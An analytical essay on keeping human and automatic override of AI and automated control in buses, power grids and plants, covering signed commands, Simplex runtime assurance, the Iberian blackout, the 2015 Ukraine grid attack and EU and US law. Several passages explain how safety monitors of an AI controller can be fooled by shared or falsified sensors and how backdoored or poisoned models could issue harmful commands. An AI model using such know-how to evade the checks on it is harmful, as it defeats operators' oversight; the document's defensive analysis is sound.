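Some transport operators already install suppliers' updates locally. Chris Steel, transport minister of the Australian Capital Territory, told its parliament in *Answer to question on notice* (Steel, 2025) that Canberra had never enabled remote updates on its current Yutong buses. Canberra's own staff install the software. England's roughly 600 Yutong buses, about 2 per cent of the country's buses, receive updates only in workshops, according to a summary of *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (Beyond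 the Vote, 2026).

Updating buses locally leaves them exposed to known weaknesses for longer than updating them remotely. If an update takes an hour per bus, ten technicians would each need 60 working hours, or a week and a half, to update 600 buses, while a remote update could repair the whole fleet overnight. Visiting 600,000 rooftop inverters individually would be impractical, and a control room that has to balance the grid within minutes could not wait for visits.

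Ruter chose a compromise. The Yutong bus has only one connection between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can isolate the bus, and can delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they arrive. But a delay also holds up urgent repairs, and isolation could block a warning from the manufacturer about a dangerous battery. Inspection may also miss a hidden function. Norway's transport ministry warns that weaknesses in vehicle software are hard to detect, and says it does not yet know enough to judge which technical measures would work.

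### Signed commands

A digital signature lets equipment reject commands from anyone without the right secret key. Each command also needs a time or serial number, so that nobody can record a genuine stop command and resend it later. Signatures would have blocked the outsiders who stopped Polish trains, unless they had stolen a key, but would not block a supplier or employee who holds a valid one.

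Checking a signature adds little delay on modern equipment. The bigger problem is keeping the override available to legitimate senders, because the railway must give them all keys, replace the keys when they expire and cancel any that are stolen. While it changes to new equipment, the railway must also decide whether new trains should still obey unsigned signals. Attackers can keep using those signals if new trains obey them, but a driver with an old radio can't warn new trains that ignore them.

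A railway could reduce the harm from both choices by responding differently to signed and unsigned stop commands. A train would brake fully after a signed command. After an unsigned one, it would slow until the driver could stop within the visible distance ahead, while a dispatcher checked whether the command was genuine. An attacker could then only slow trains down. However, a train might stop too late if the unsigned command was genuine and the danger lay around the next bend. Engineers would have to test how often that might happen before adopting this rule.

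### Two-person approval

Requiring two people to approve a command makes it harder for one malicious or mistaken person to cause harm, but it also makes genuine commands slower and less reliable. If each person can respond in time on 95 per cent of occasions, both can do so on only about 90 per cent, so the failure rate rises from 5 to about 10 per cent.

A company can improve this by letting any two of five people on duty approve the command. If their absences are independent, fewer than two would be available on only about 3 occasions in 100,000. But a telephone failure could cut off all five at once, and an attacker could choose that moment to strike. The company also has to pay for more staff.

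After the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that two authorised people remain in the cockpit at all times. It later let airlines decide, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. The rule took a crew member out of the cabin and kept the cockpit door open longer. That crew member might not have been able to stop a determined pilot anyway.

Two-person approval is easier to justify for commands that can wait or that affect many units, such as an update to every inverter, than for stopping one car that is about to hit someone. A sensible rule would let any one agent stop a single car but require two people to check the reason separately before the whole fleet is stopped.

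### Limits on how far one command reaches

A company can also make large commands take effect in stages. Suppose a taxi company's system stops at most 50 cars every two minutes. An attacker who tries to stop 1,000 cars has stopped 150 after five minutes. If staff notice the attack by then and cancel the command, the other 850 keep running. The limit works only if the attacker can't change it with the password used to send the command, so it should be kept in a separate system.

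The limit does harm in a real emergency. If a faulty update makes every car ignore red lights, the last 50 cars receive the stop command 38 minutes after the first 50. The company could let two people lift the limit, or stop the most dangerous cars first. It could also install updates in stages, so that a fault rarely reaches the whole fleet.

Grid regulators could apply similar limits to suppliers. SolarPower Europe recommends that the EU prevent companies outside its own and other secure jurisdictions from remotely controlling solar equipment above a critical threshold. The limit would cover software updates as well as direct commands. Lithuanian authorities are exploring an approach in which high-risk suppliers leave remote maintenance to other companies. But a limit based only on a supplier's country would still let large Western manufacturers switch off more than 3 GW, and criminals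 could break into their systems too.

Buying from several suppliers also limits how much equipment one command can reach, but the benefit is smaller if the suppliers share software. According to Ruter, experts found weaknesses, which have since been repaired, in an update platform used by Yutong and other customers. A buyer would need to know who operates two suppliers' update systems before counting the suppliers as independent.

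Changing suppliers costs money and can slow construction. Krone's *Wirbel um neue EU-Regeln für China-Wechselrichter* cites industry data suggesting that inverters made in the EU cost 20 to 40 per cent more than Chinese ones, which raises the cost of a complete solar installation by about 2 per cent. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that central and eastern Europe will lose at least 5 per cent of its planned solar and storage installations through 2030, according to Energy Global's *EU inverter restrictions could cut forecast CEE solar and storage installations*. The European Commission nevertheless refused to delay its phase-out of Chinese inverters (Euronews, *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters*, 2026). Norway's ministry is prepared to let local authorities buy some buses that are not emission-free if they can't otherwise find enough from trusted suppliers.

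## Automatic safety limits and manual fallback

Even a well-protected override is useless if nobody has time to operate it. Vehicles and grid equipment can fail within seconds, so engineers give them safety limits that act automatically. People are more useful in slower events, such as restoring a town's electricity after an attack, as long as the equipment still has manual controls.

### Comparing time scales

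| Action | Typical time |
|---|---|
| A protective relay detects a fault and its breaker opens | About 0.1 seconds |
| A car brakes from 60 km/h to a stop | About 2.4 seconds, excluding reaction time |
| A driver takes over after a request from the car | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Continental Europe's fast reserve reaches full power after a sudden shortage | Up to 30 seconds |
| A control-room operator diagnoses a problem, chooses an action and issues the command | Minutes |

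Frequency control combines automatic and human action. When a power station fails, other generators and batteries measure the fall in frequency themselves and raise their output within seconds, without an instruction from the control room. This stops the fall but leaves the frequency too low. Over the next several minutes, software or an operator activates slower reserves, which bring the frequency back to 50 hertz and free the fast reserves for the next failure.

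### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. It was not a cyberattack. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, attributes it to many interacting technical factors, including weak voltage control.

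Voltage in a high-voltage grid depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can absorb reactive power to hold the voltage down, and so can large coils called shunt reactors. When a generator disconnects, the grid loses whatever it was absorbing and the voltage rises. Other generators may then disconnect to protect themselves, which raises the voltage further. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the final sequence:

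| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnected in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnected across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency fell, and the peninsula lost step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected |

The first of these losses came 24 seconds before the separation from France and Morocco. Spain's operators switch shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 they had about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity connected. They had disconnected some reactors earlier, when the voltage was low, and could not connect the remaining capacity in time.

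Some of the automation also failed to stop the blackout. Spain and Portugal have automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers to save the rest of the grid. It worked as designed, but the problem was too much voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Many wind and solar plants also kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond to the voltage. The automation had to act quickly, but it also had to respond to the high voltage by lowering it.

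### A simple controller that can take over from the AI

Engineers can let an AI control fast equipment without trusting it completely. In a design called Simplex, the AI stays in control only while a simpler controller could still take over and keep the equipment safe. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new, complex controllers on safety-critical equipment.

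The design has three parts, for which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) gives a compact notation. A high-performance controller Cₚ, here the AI, proposes a command. A decision module checks it. A high-assurance controller Cₐ takes over if the check fails. If x is the current state of the equipment and T is the time until the next check, the switching rule is:

- use Cₚ(x) if every state the equipment could reach within T lies in R
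- otherwise use Cₐ(x)

R is the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the equipment safe. It is smaller than the set of states that are currently safe. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. The decision module therefore has to switch to the simple controller well before the equipment reaches the edge of the safe region.

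For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the simple controller only has to brake. The AI's command passes if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

d > vT + ½aT² + v′r + v′²/(2b) + m, where v′ = v + aT

The first two terms are the distance the car travels before the next check, at speed v and with the acceleration a that the AI commands. The third is the distance it travels during the delay r before the brakes take effect. The fourth is the braking distance at deceleration b, and m is a safety margin.

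Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the module checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond and then slow the car by 5 metres per second every second, and the margin is 5 metres.

| AI's command | Distance needed | Result at 53.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 2 + 6 + 40 + 5 = 53 metres | Passes |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 2.0 + 6.1 + 40.8 + 5 = 53.9 metres | Fails, so the car brakes |

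If the AI keeps the car at the same speed, the obstacle is 51.5 metres away at the next check. The command fails that check, so the simple controller brakes and the car stops 5.5 metres short. A driver who needed the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would travel 54.4 metres before touching the brake, and would hit the obstacle at full speed.

The check is more complicated in real traffic because other vehicles move. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates all the positions the car could reach. The system switches to the safety controller if any of these positions overlap with an obstacle or with the positions another vehicle could reach.

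*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the simple controller does not need to do the AI's job. The braking controller in the example cannot navigate a city, but engineers can check its few lines of logic much more thoroughly than a neural network. A grid needs a different simple controller because stopping is not safe there. It might use fixed rules to hold voltages steady, without the AI's savings.

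Proving in advance that the simple controller is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the design provably prevented collisions. This guarantee applies to the researchers' model of the aircraft, and real aircraft may behave differently.

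The calculation also depends on accurate measurements. If the decision module gets the distance from the car's main lidar, an attacker who uses a laser to hide a pedestrian from the AI also hides the pedestrian from the module. A separate radar with its own processor would be harder to fool at the same time. In a grid, the module could measure the voltage locally instead of using the control room's estimate.

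A decision module can also check people's commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists a human pilot among the possible high-performance controllers. If an operator's override must pass the same check as the AI's commands, an attacker who takes control of the override cannot use it to push the equipment past its limits. However, an operator who knows that a limit is wrong cannot exceed it either, at least not quickly.

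Someone must also decide when the AI gets control back. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) says that in the traditional design it never does. The paper introduces a version that returns control to the AI automatically and retrains it after it proposes an unsafe command. That suits an ordinary mistake, but after an attack the AI might regain control while the attacker is still active, and retrain on data the attacker has falsified. A person should therefore investigate first, which is usually possible because the simple controller has already dealt with the immediate danger.

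### Safety instrumented systems

Industrial plants use a cruder version of the same idea. A safety instrumented system, like the one the Triton attackers reprogrammed, works separately from the main controller and doesn't check its commands. If the pressure in a boiler passes a fixed limit, the safety system cuts off the fuel, whatever the main controller commands.

Suppose the main controller lets a boiler reach a dangerous pressure once every ten years, and the safety system fails on one in 1,000 of these occasions. A dangerous pressure then goes unchecked once in 10,000 years on average. If the plant installs an AI controller that makes this mistake ten times as often, that still happens only once in 1,000 years. The safety system therefore lets the plant use an AI that nobody fully understands.

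But the calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. An attacker who can reach both will disable the safety system before raising the pressure, so the one-in-1,000 figure no longer applies. Putting the AI and the safety system on the same network gives attackers a route from one to the other, and an AI with permission to change safety limits could remove the protection by mistake.

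CISA and its partner agencies say that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions for operational technology (OT). They prefer designs that push data out to the AI without giving it ongoing access to the equipment's network. With a one-way link, an AI could read a boiler's pressure to forecast maintenance, but neither the AI nor anyone who broke into it could send a command back. However, engineers would have to visit the plant to change a safety limit.

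### Shedding load without an operator

Operators cannot always rely on simple rules to decide which customers to disconnect. Tackett and colleagues studied an "instability attack", in which an attacker links separate parts of a grid so that a small disturbance feeds back on itself and grows. In their simulation of a 14-bus grid, disconnecting the customers at one bus stopped one such attack but made another worse, so operators who followed a fixed list could worsen an attack.

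The researchers' model receives ten seconds of measurements and predicts whether disconnecting a particular bus's customers would stabilise the grid. Their published scores on 2,561 test cases correspond to roughly these numbers:

| True effect of disconnecting | Model approves | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Grid stabilises (599 cases) | 407 | 192 |
| Grid does not stabilise (1,962 cases) | 21 | 1,941 |

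The model was right in 92 per cent of cases, but a program that rejected every disconnection would have been right in 77 per cent. The success rate of its approvals is a more useful measure: 95 per cent of the disconnections it approved would have worked, compared with 23 per cent of those chosen at random. The model rejects almost a third of the disconnections that would have worked because the researchers set it to be cautious. They consider a wrong approval much more dangerous than a missed opportunity.

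Tackett and colleagues leave the final choice to an operator or another algorithm. An operator could consider which customers matter most, but may not have time. If an instability grew as fast as the Iberian collapse, ten seconds of measurements would leave 14 seconds to decide and act. A utility could instead have people agree in advance which customers the software may disconnect, excluding hospitals, and then let the software act alone.

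The test results do not yet justify that. For some attacks, no single disconnection worked, and the model considers only one at a time. The researchers warn that several copies acting separately could destabilise the grid. Control rooms often collect data too slowly for the model, and nobody has tested how it performs when an attacker falsifies a sensor. All the researchers are affiliated with Achilles Heel Technologies, whose simulator produced the data. Independent tests on a larger grid, with noisy and falsified measurements, would be a sensible next step.

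### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 pm on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distribution company saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers. At roughly the same time, attackers sent commands directly to a second company's control software. Half an hour later they took over the screens of a third. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the attacks affected more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the cybersecurity training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's threat-sharing centre E-ISAC, had counted at least 27 substations but said the true number was probably higher.

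The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They got in by sending emails with infected attachments, then stole the passwords of legitimate users, which let them open the breakers with the companies' own software. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, based on interviews with the companies' staff, includes a later update that attributes the attack to Russian state actors.

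After opening the breakers to cut off the power, the attackers tried to delay its return. They locked operators out of their workstations and wiped computers. They corrupted the devices that carry commands from the control room to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely even from a working computer. They also scheduled backup power supplies at the companies to switch off, and flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

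The companies sent staff to the substations. According to SANS, the crews switched the equipment from automatic to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand, which restored all service within three to six hours. Behr and Sobczak point out in *Utilities Look Back To The Future For Hands-On Cyberdefense* that the crews could do this because the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls.

Idaho National Laboratory reports, however, that more than two months later the companies still could not operate the substations' breakers remotely. Customers had electricity, but a new fault could require workers to drive to a substation again.

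### Could a more automated grid do this?

SANS warns that utilities which rely more on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. Staffing is one obstacle. Suppose a utility has ten crews and each substation visit takes 45 minutes, including the drive. The crews would need just under four hours to visit 50 substations and more than 22 hours to visit 300.

Keeping people at the substations takes far more staff. Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. Staffing all 50 substations this way would take 210 people. A company that has run its substations remotely for 20 years is unlikely to employ that many people who know how to operate the switchgear on site.

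Ukraine's crews also had an easier task than restarting a dead grid, because the attack affected a small part of the country's demand and they could reconnect customers to a grid that was still running. After the Iberian blackout, operators had to start some power stations without outside electricity and join the restored areas together. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first attempts failed, and that Portugal's grid was back at 00:22 the next day and Spain's at about 04:00. Even with no attacker interfering, restoration took roughly 12 hours in Portugal and 15 and a half hours in Spain.

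Human crews can't take over some of an AI's work, such as adjusting thousands of batteries and solar inverters every few seconds. The fallback then has to be a simpler grid, with fewer power sources and perhaps rationed electricity. SANS and E-ISAC recommend being able to run the system as separate islands if some equipment will take a long time to replace.

They also recommend keeping spares of the communication devices that the attackers destroyed, giving staff a second way to talk, and storing clean copies of software and settings where an attacker can't alter them. Crews would also need printed diagrams, since the usual ones may be on a computer that no longer starts. The most basic requirement is a working manual control on each important breaker. Removing old controls during an upgrade may save a utility money on maintenance, but it may also remove the only way to restore power after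 an attack.

Fallback equipment is of little use if staff have never practiced with it. SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to rehearse cutting off remote access and separating the control system from other networks, and to vary the scenarios because attackers adapt. CISA suggests a more demanding drill, in which staff assume the control system is actively working against safe operation. Crews would then have to check each breaker's position by eye.

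A drill should also measure how long crews take to restore service. If they need two hours to restore five substations on a quiet afternoon, the company can estimate how long 50 would take and decide whether its customers could wait that long in winter. Occasional drills also slow the loss of skill that automation causes.

### Dividing the work

People did well in Ukraine because they had hours to act and could see the breakers for themselves, whereas people in Spain had only seconds. This suggests that automation should enforce the safety limits, while people decide how the system runs before and after an emergency.

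People's choices before an emergency matter a great deal. According to ENTSO-E, the first significant voltage swings on the day of the Iberian blackout began at 10:30, two hours before the collapse. Operators damped oscillations in the grid, but their measures also raised the voltage, which stayed within its permitted range. EPRG (2026), an energy research group at the University of Cambridge, points out that only ten conventional power stations were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. More plants with this ability, or reactors that switched automatically, would have given the grid more protection when the fast phase began, and planners and operators have hours or months to arrange such measures.

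An AI-assisted control room could apply the same division. Relays and decision modules would enforce the limits on voltage, current and speed. Operators would decide whether the AI acts alone, needs prior approval or gives way to the fallback, for example when a storm is coming or someone has found an intruder. CISA recommends setting thresholds in advance for returning to non-AI systems, so that operators don't have to debate during an emergency whether the AI is performing badly enough to switch. After a shutdown, people would find the cause and restore service step by step.

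### Objections to automatic limits

Automatic limits sometimes act when nothing is wrong. One faulty pressure sensor can shut down a plant, and managers who lose money on repeated false trips may be tempted to raise the limit or switch it off. Engineers reduce this problem by installing three sensors and programming the system to shut down the plant only when at least two detect danger, so a single false reading no longer stops it. If each sensor misses a real danger one time in 100, the system misses it only about three times in 10,000, provided the sensors fail independently. But an attacker who can falsify the readings of two sensors can still cause a shutdown or prevent one.

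Another objection is that independent sensors, manual controls and trained crews cost money and may go unused for years. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* adds that engineers must design the switching rule separately for each use. The limits also remove some of the AI's benefit, because a cautious decision module will sometimes block a safe action. A utility could reasonably skip a separate module for an AI that only forecasts maintenance. The expense is easier to justify where one bad command could injure people or black out a city.

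The hardest objection to answer is that the limit itself may be wrong. In the driving example, the module assumes that the brakes slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. If a wet road reduces this to 4, the car hits the obstacle at about 22 km/h even though the module works as designed. Assuming 4 would prevent the crash, but the car would then have to start braking 10 metres earlier, even on a dry road.

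Spain's grid allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before automatic protection disconnected generators. ENTSO-E found that many generators' protection settings violated the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. The devices disconnected plants to protect them, and the combined disconnections contributed to the grid's collapse.

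Operators could not have solved this in 24 seconds with a button that bypasses a limit, and an attacker could use the same button. Engineers have to find such errors beforehand by testing the limits of many devices together in simulations and comparing the settings in the field with the approved ones. That comparison would also reveal changes an attacker had made to a relay.

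## What laws and official guidance require of human control

A company can save money by cutting manual controls and trained crews, unless the law requires them. Some legislators want to require human control of AI by law. How much protection such a law gives depends on what a person must be able to do, how quickly they must be able to do it, and who must secure the controls against attackers.

| Text and its status in October 2026 | What a person must be able to do | Time limit | Who must secure the means |
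|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties for infrastructure start in December 2027) | Override the AI, or stop it in a safe state | None | The AI's supplier |
| Montana's 2025 bill, first version (never became law) | Disable the AI and return to human control | "A reasonable amount of time" | Nobody named |
| Montana's 2025 law (in force) | Nothing specific | None | Nobody named |
| California's SB 833 (failed) | Watch the AI and approve its actions | Approval before the action, with an exception | State agencies assess the risks yearly |
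| California's SB 1011, first version (failed) | Override any output and approve high-risk ones | Approval before the action | Nobody named |
| Guidance from nine security agencies (voluntary) | Stay in the loop when AI controls equipment | None | The equipment's owner |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping (in force) | Take back the driving | At least 10 seconds after the car's request | The car's manufacturer |

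### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by use, including AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. *Article 14* requires the supplier to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

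The reference to a safe state makes this better than a duty to provide only a stop button. The safe state concerns the AI, not the equipment it controls, so a supplier could plausibly comply by having a grid controller hand over to fixed rules while the power stays on. But the Act does not clearly require a fallback, since Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to make a system robust. A utility could therefore have a working stop button but nobody able to take over once the AI stops.

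Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no time limit for human intervention. It requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. This flexibility makes sense because no single limit would suit both a system that forecasts maintenance and one that controls voltage. However, it leaves inspectors without a figure to test a control room against.

The supervisor must also be able to "remain aware" of people's tendency to rely too much on automation. Awareness may not help much, since even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare failures. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identifications, such as matching a face to a name, so this requirement does not cover a decision to stop a power station.

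Article 15 requires suppliers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to corrupted training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to mislead the model, according to the binding text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page mentions poisoning and adversarial inputs. The article also requires resilience against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter how the system works, which should cover a forged stop command. It offers less protection against an employee or supplier whose access is genuine.

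Neither article requires the supervisor to have a separate source of information. If an attacker falsifies the grid's meters, the supervisor may see the same false overload as the AI and approve the wrong action, even though the stop button works. The Act also does not protect older overrides that involve no AI, such as the Polish railway's radio-stop. The EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, covers energy and transport companies whether or not they use AI, so it matters at least as much as the Act for those overrides.

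### Which systems the Act covers, and when

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act, citing delays to technical standards and national enforcement bodies. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts.

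For systems already on the market by the starting date, the duties generally apply only if the design changes significantly. A utility could therefore install an AI in 2027 and run it for many years without meeting Article 14. Much will depend on whether regulators treat regular retraining as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply even without such a change, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the deadline.

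The Omnibus also narrows the meaning of "safety component". Under its preamble, a component qualifies only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI intended solely to optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a service does not qualify.

Article 14 might therefore cover a tool that already has a human in charge but not one that acts alone. TenneT's GridOptions, which helps operators relieve overloaded lines and needs their approval for every action, might count as a safety component. A program like Swissgrid's autopilot acts without approval, but its supplier could describe it as a way to buy reserve power more cheaply. Switzerland is outside the EU, but an EU operator could buy a similar program. A regulator could dispute the supplier's description, since a failure to activate reserves can endanger people, but it would have to argue this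 product by product.

### Montana's shutdown duty

Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) initially set requirements for organisations whose critical infrastructure facilities were controlled wholly or partly by AI. The organisation had to be able to disable the AI's control "and revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause when ordering one. It also had to test a plan for running the facility without the AI, and review that plan every year.

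This version would have helped against a poisoned model or an AI that exceeded its instructions. It also accounted for the risk that switching off the AI might cut off power. The duty to test the plan was perhaps its best feature, because a test can reveal that a manual control no longer works or that nobody remembers how to use it. The word "reasonable" would have been open to argument, because half an hour might be reasonable at a heating plant but too slow for a power grid like the Iberian one, which collapsed in less than half a minute.

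The bill did not require anyone to secure the disabling command. A utility could apparently have complied by using a remote switch whose password it also used at other sites, much like the remote access that attackers exploited in Poland. Attackers would then have had a new way to take the AI out of service.

The Montana Legislature removed the shutdown duty from its *Right to Compute Act* (2025) before passing it. The act requires only a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised standard, and it mentions neither a stop function nor a fallback. The organisation writes the policy after deploying the AI, and Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) sets no deadline for doing so. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. A utility may still include a tested fallback in its policy, but the law does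 not require one.

The final law also covers fewer systems. It applies only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define. It exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task, and systems that give recommendations in ordinary language under a policy forbidding unlawful content. A language-model agent that reviews requests to take power lines out of service might therefore be exempt, even if its advice led to a blackout.

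MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports the removal of the shutdown duty but gives no reason for it. It quotes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, saying that most states are going in the wrong direction on AI "because of fear-mongering" and are being unfair to business. But he was speaking about state rules in general, and his own bill had contained the shutdown duty, so the remark does not explain the removal.

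The change could also make a later rule requiring a stop function harder to defend. The law is mainly meant to protect the private use of computers from government restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". The first version listed the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as an example of such an interest, but the final version lists a risk management policy instead. The examples are not exhaustive, so a state agency could still argue for a stop function, but without its clearest legal support.

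### California's prior-approval bill

California's Senate passed SB 833 in 2025 without a vote against it. In *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from his office, Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, argued that it would put "a human in the loop" in critical infrastructure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), state agencies that use AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure would have needed a person to monitor the AI in real time and approve each action beforehand. If an agency's oversight staff found that approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead.

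Some exception was necessary. The committee notes that California's transport department uses AI in pilot areas to adjust traffic signals. If such a system changed the timing at 100 junctions every 90 seconds, staff would have to approve 4,000 changes an hour. At ten seconds each, this would take 12 people working without a break, and they would probably start approving changes without looking at them.

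But periodic review protects against far fewer threats. A monthly comparison with reliable meters might catch a forecasting model that drifts by 1 per cent a week. It would find a wrong command triggered by a backdoor only after the damage was done. Under the exception, the bill would still have required real-time monitoring, but not that the person monitoring be able to stop or override the AI.

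An earlier version, which CalMatters' *SB 833* reproduces, exempted existing systems only if oversight would cause an immediate pause that destabilised them. This test is more precise than "substantially disruptive", but the earlier version also removed the monitoring duty. The later wording relied heavily on agencies' judgement, which the committee had reason to doubt. When the state asked 204 public bodies whether they used high-risk automated decision systems, 198 replied and none said yes. The committee found this difficult to reconcile with the growing use of AI in infrastructure. Some of the replies may have been correct, because the survey's definition focused on decisions such as access to housing or credit.

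The bill also did not cover many of the organisations that run infrastructure, including privately owned utilities and driverless taxi companies. The committee cites the California Independent System Operator's use of AI, but that organisation is a non-profit corporation and might not have counted as a state agency.

Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, supported the bill because "trial and error is not an option with critical infrastructure". Industry opponents led by TechNet, a technology trade association, objected mainly to a separate duty to report AI incidents. They argued that the state might fail to protect confidential reports from criminals or foreign governments. McNerney agreed to remove this duty, partly because it might conflict with other bills.

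The concern was legitimate, since a detailed account of a failure could help an attacker repeat it. But removing the reports also gave up useful evidence, because each would have had to state whether human oversight detected or prevented the incident. Even with the technical details kept secret, yearly totals could have shown how often supervisors succeeded.

The bill stalled in the Assembly in 2025, and the Appropriations Committee held it again on 13 August 2026. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists its decisions but not its reasons. The two-year legislative session ended that month, so McNerney would need to introduce a new bill.

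### California's override bill for utilities

While SB 833 was stalled, McNerney proposed SB 1011, a bill aimed at electricity and gas utilities. *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the bill as McNerney's second try. The first version of SB 1011 required every utility to let qualified staff override or change the output of an automated decision system, according to the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026). It also required human approval for high-risk systems and barred utilities from letting them act independently.

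The bill would have required a log of every automated action, which would have helped utilities reconstruct what went wrong. Utilities would also have had to test systems for 18 months, or a period set by the regulator, with a person checking each change. A long trial can expose a faulty model, although a backdoor could stay hidden. If the rule also applied to updates, it might have left known weaknesses unpatched for more than a year.

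The main problem was the definition of an automated decision system, which covered much more than AI. The bill exempted spam filters and calculators but not reclosers, devices that disconnect a power line when they detect a fault and reconnect it if the fault has gone. The committee warned that requiring human approval of every output could stop utilities from using reclosers and valves that automatically shut off gas in an earthquake. A person would then have to approve closing the valve while gas escaped. As written, the duty could have made the grid and gas network more dangerous even without an attack.

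Several labour unions sponsored the bill. McNerney argued that unchecked AI could cause equipment failures, outages and life-threatening hazards, and that workers needed protection from job losses. The bill limited layoffs and required notice to unions, which served the unions' interests but could also have helped utilities keep people who know how to operate equipment by hand. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decision systems at publicly owned utilities. Utilities had a financial interest in avoiding the rules, but the committee's analysis supported their warning about reclosers.

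McNerney then accepted a much more flexible version. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1011* (2026) no longer lists a general override duty. The bill it describes would have required the state's utility regulator to adopt AI standards by January 2028, including human review and approval of AI that was high-risk, affected safety or significantly affected operations. The analysis notes that the regulator might have to judge uses of AI case by case. The regulator could then have required approval for a planned switching operation, for example, but not for a valve that must close in seconds.

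The California Chamber of Commerce argued that even the revised bill's definition of AI would cover power station controls and other technology that utilities had used for decades. The Southern California Public Power Authority complained that publicly owned utilities would have to write a policy even if they used no AI. Other opponents doubted that the regulator had the expertise. Still, the revised bill did not itself forbid fast automation, so the danger to reclosers would have depended on the standards the regulator wrote.

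On 28 May 2026, the Senate moved the bill to its inactive file at McNerney's request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). It did not pass before the session ended.

### Voluntary guidance for operators

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies covers several points that the American bills left out. The agencies advise owners to limit AI that actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, to decide in advance when to return to a non-AI system, and to watch for the loss of manual skills, a risk that a stop button does not reduce.

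EU law has become weaker in this respect. The AI Act originally required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough to work with it. According to the Omnibus preamble, companies now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. Even the original requirement concerned understanding AI, which is different from knowing how to close a circuit breaker by hand.

The agencies also recommend contracts that let the owner disable AI in purchased equipment, and designs that send data out to the AI without letting it send commands back. These measures limit what a supplier, or an attacker who has broken into its systems, can do. But "human in the loop" could mean that a person must approve actions in advance or only supervise them, and a utility could choose whichever was cheaper. A small utility may also lack the bargaining power to get such a contract.

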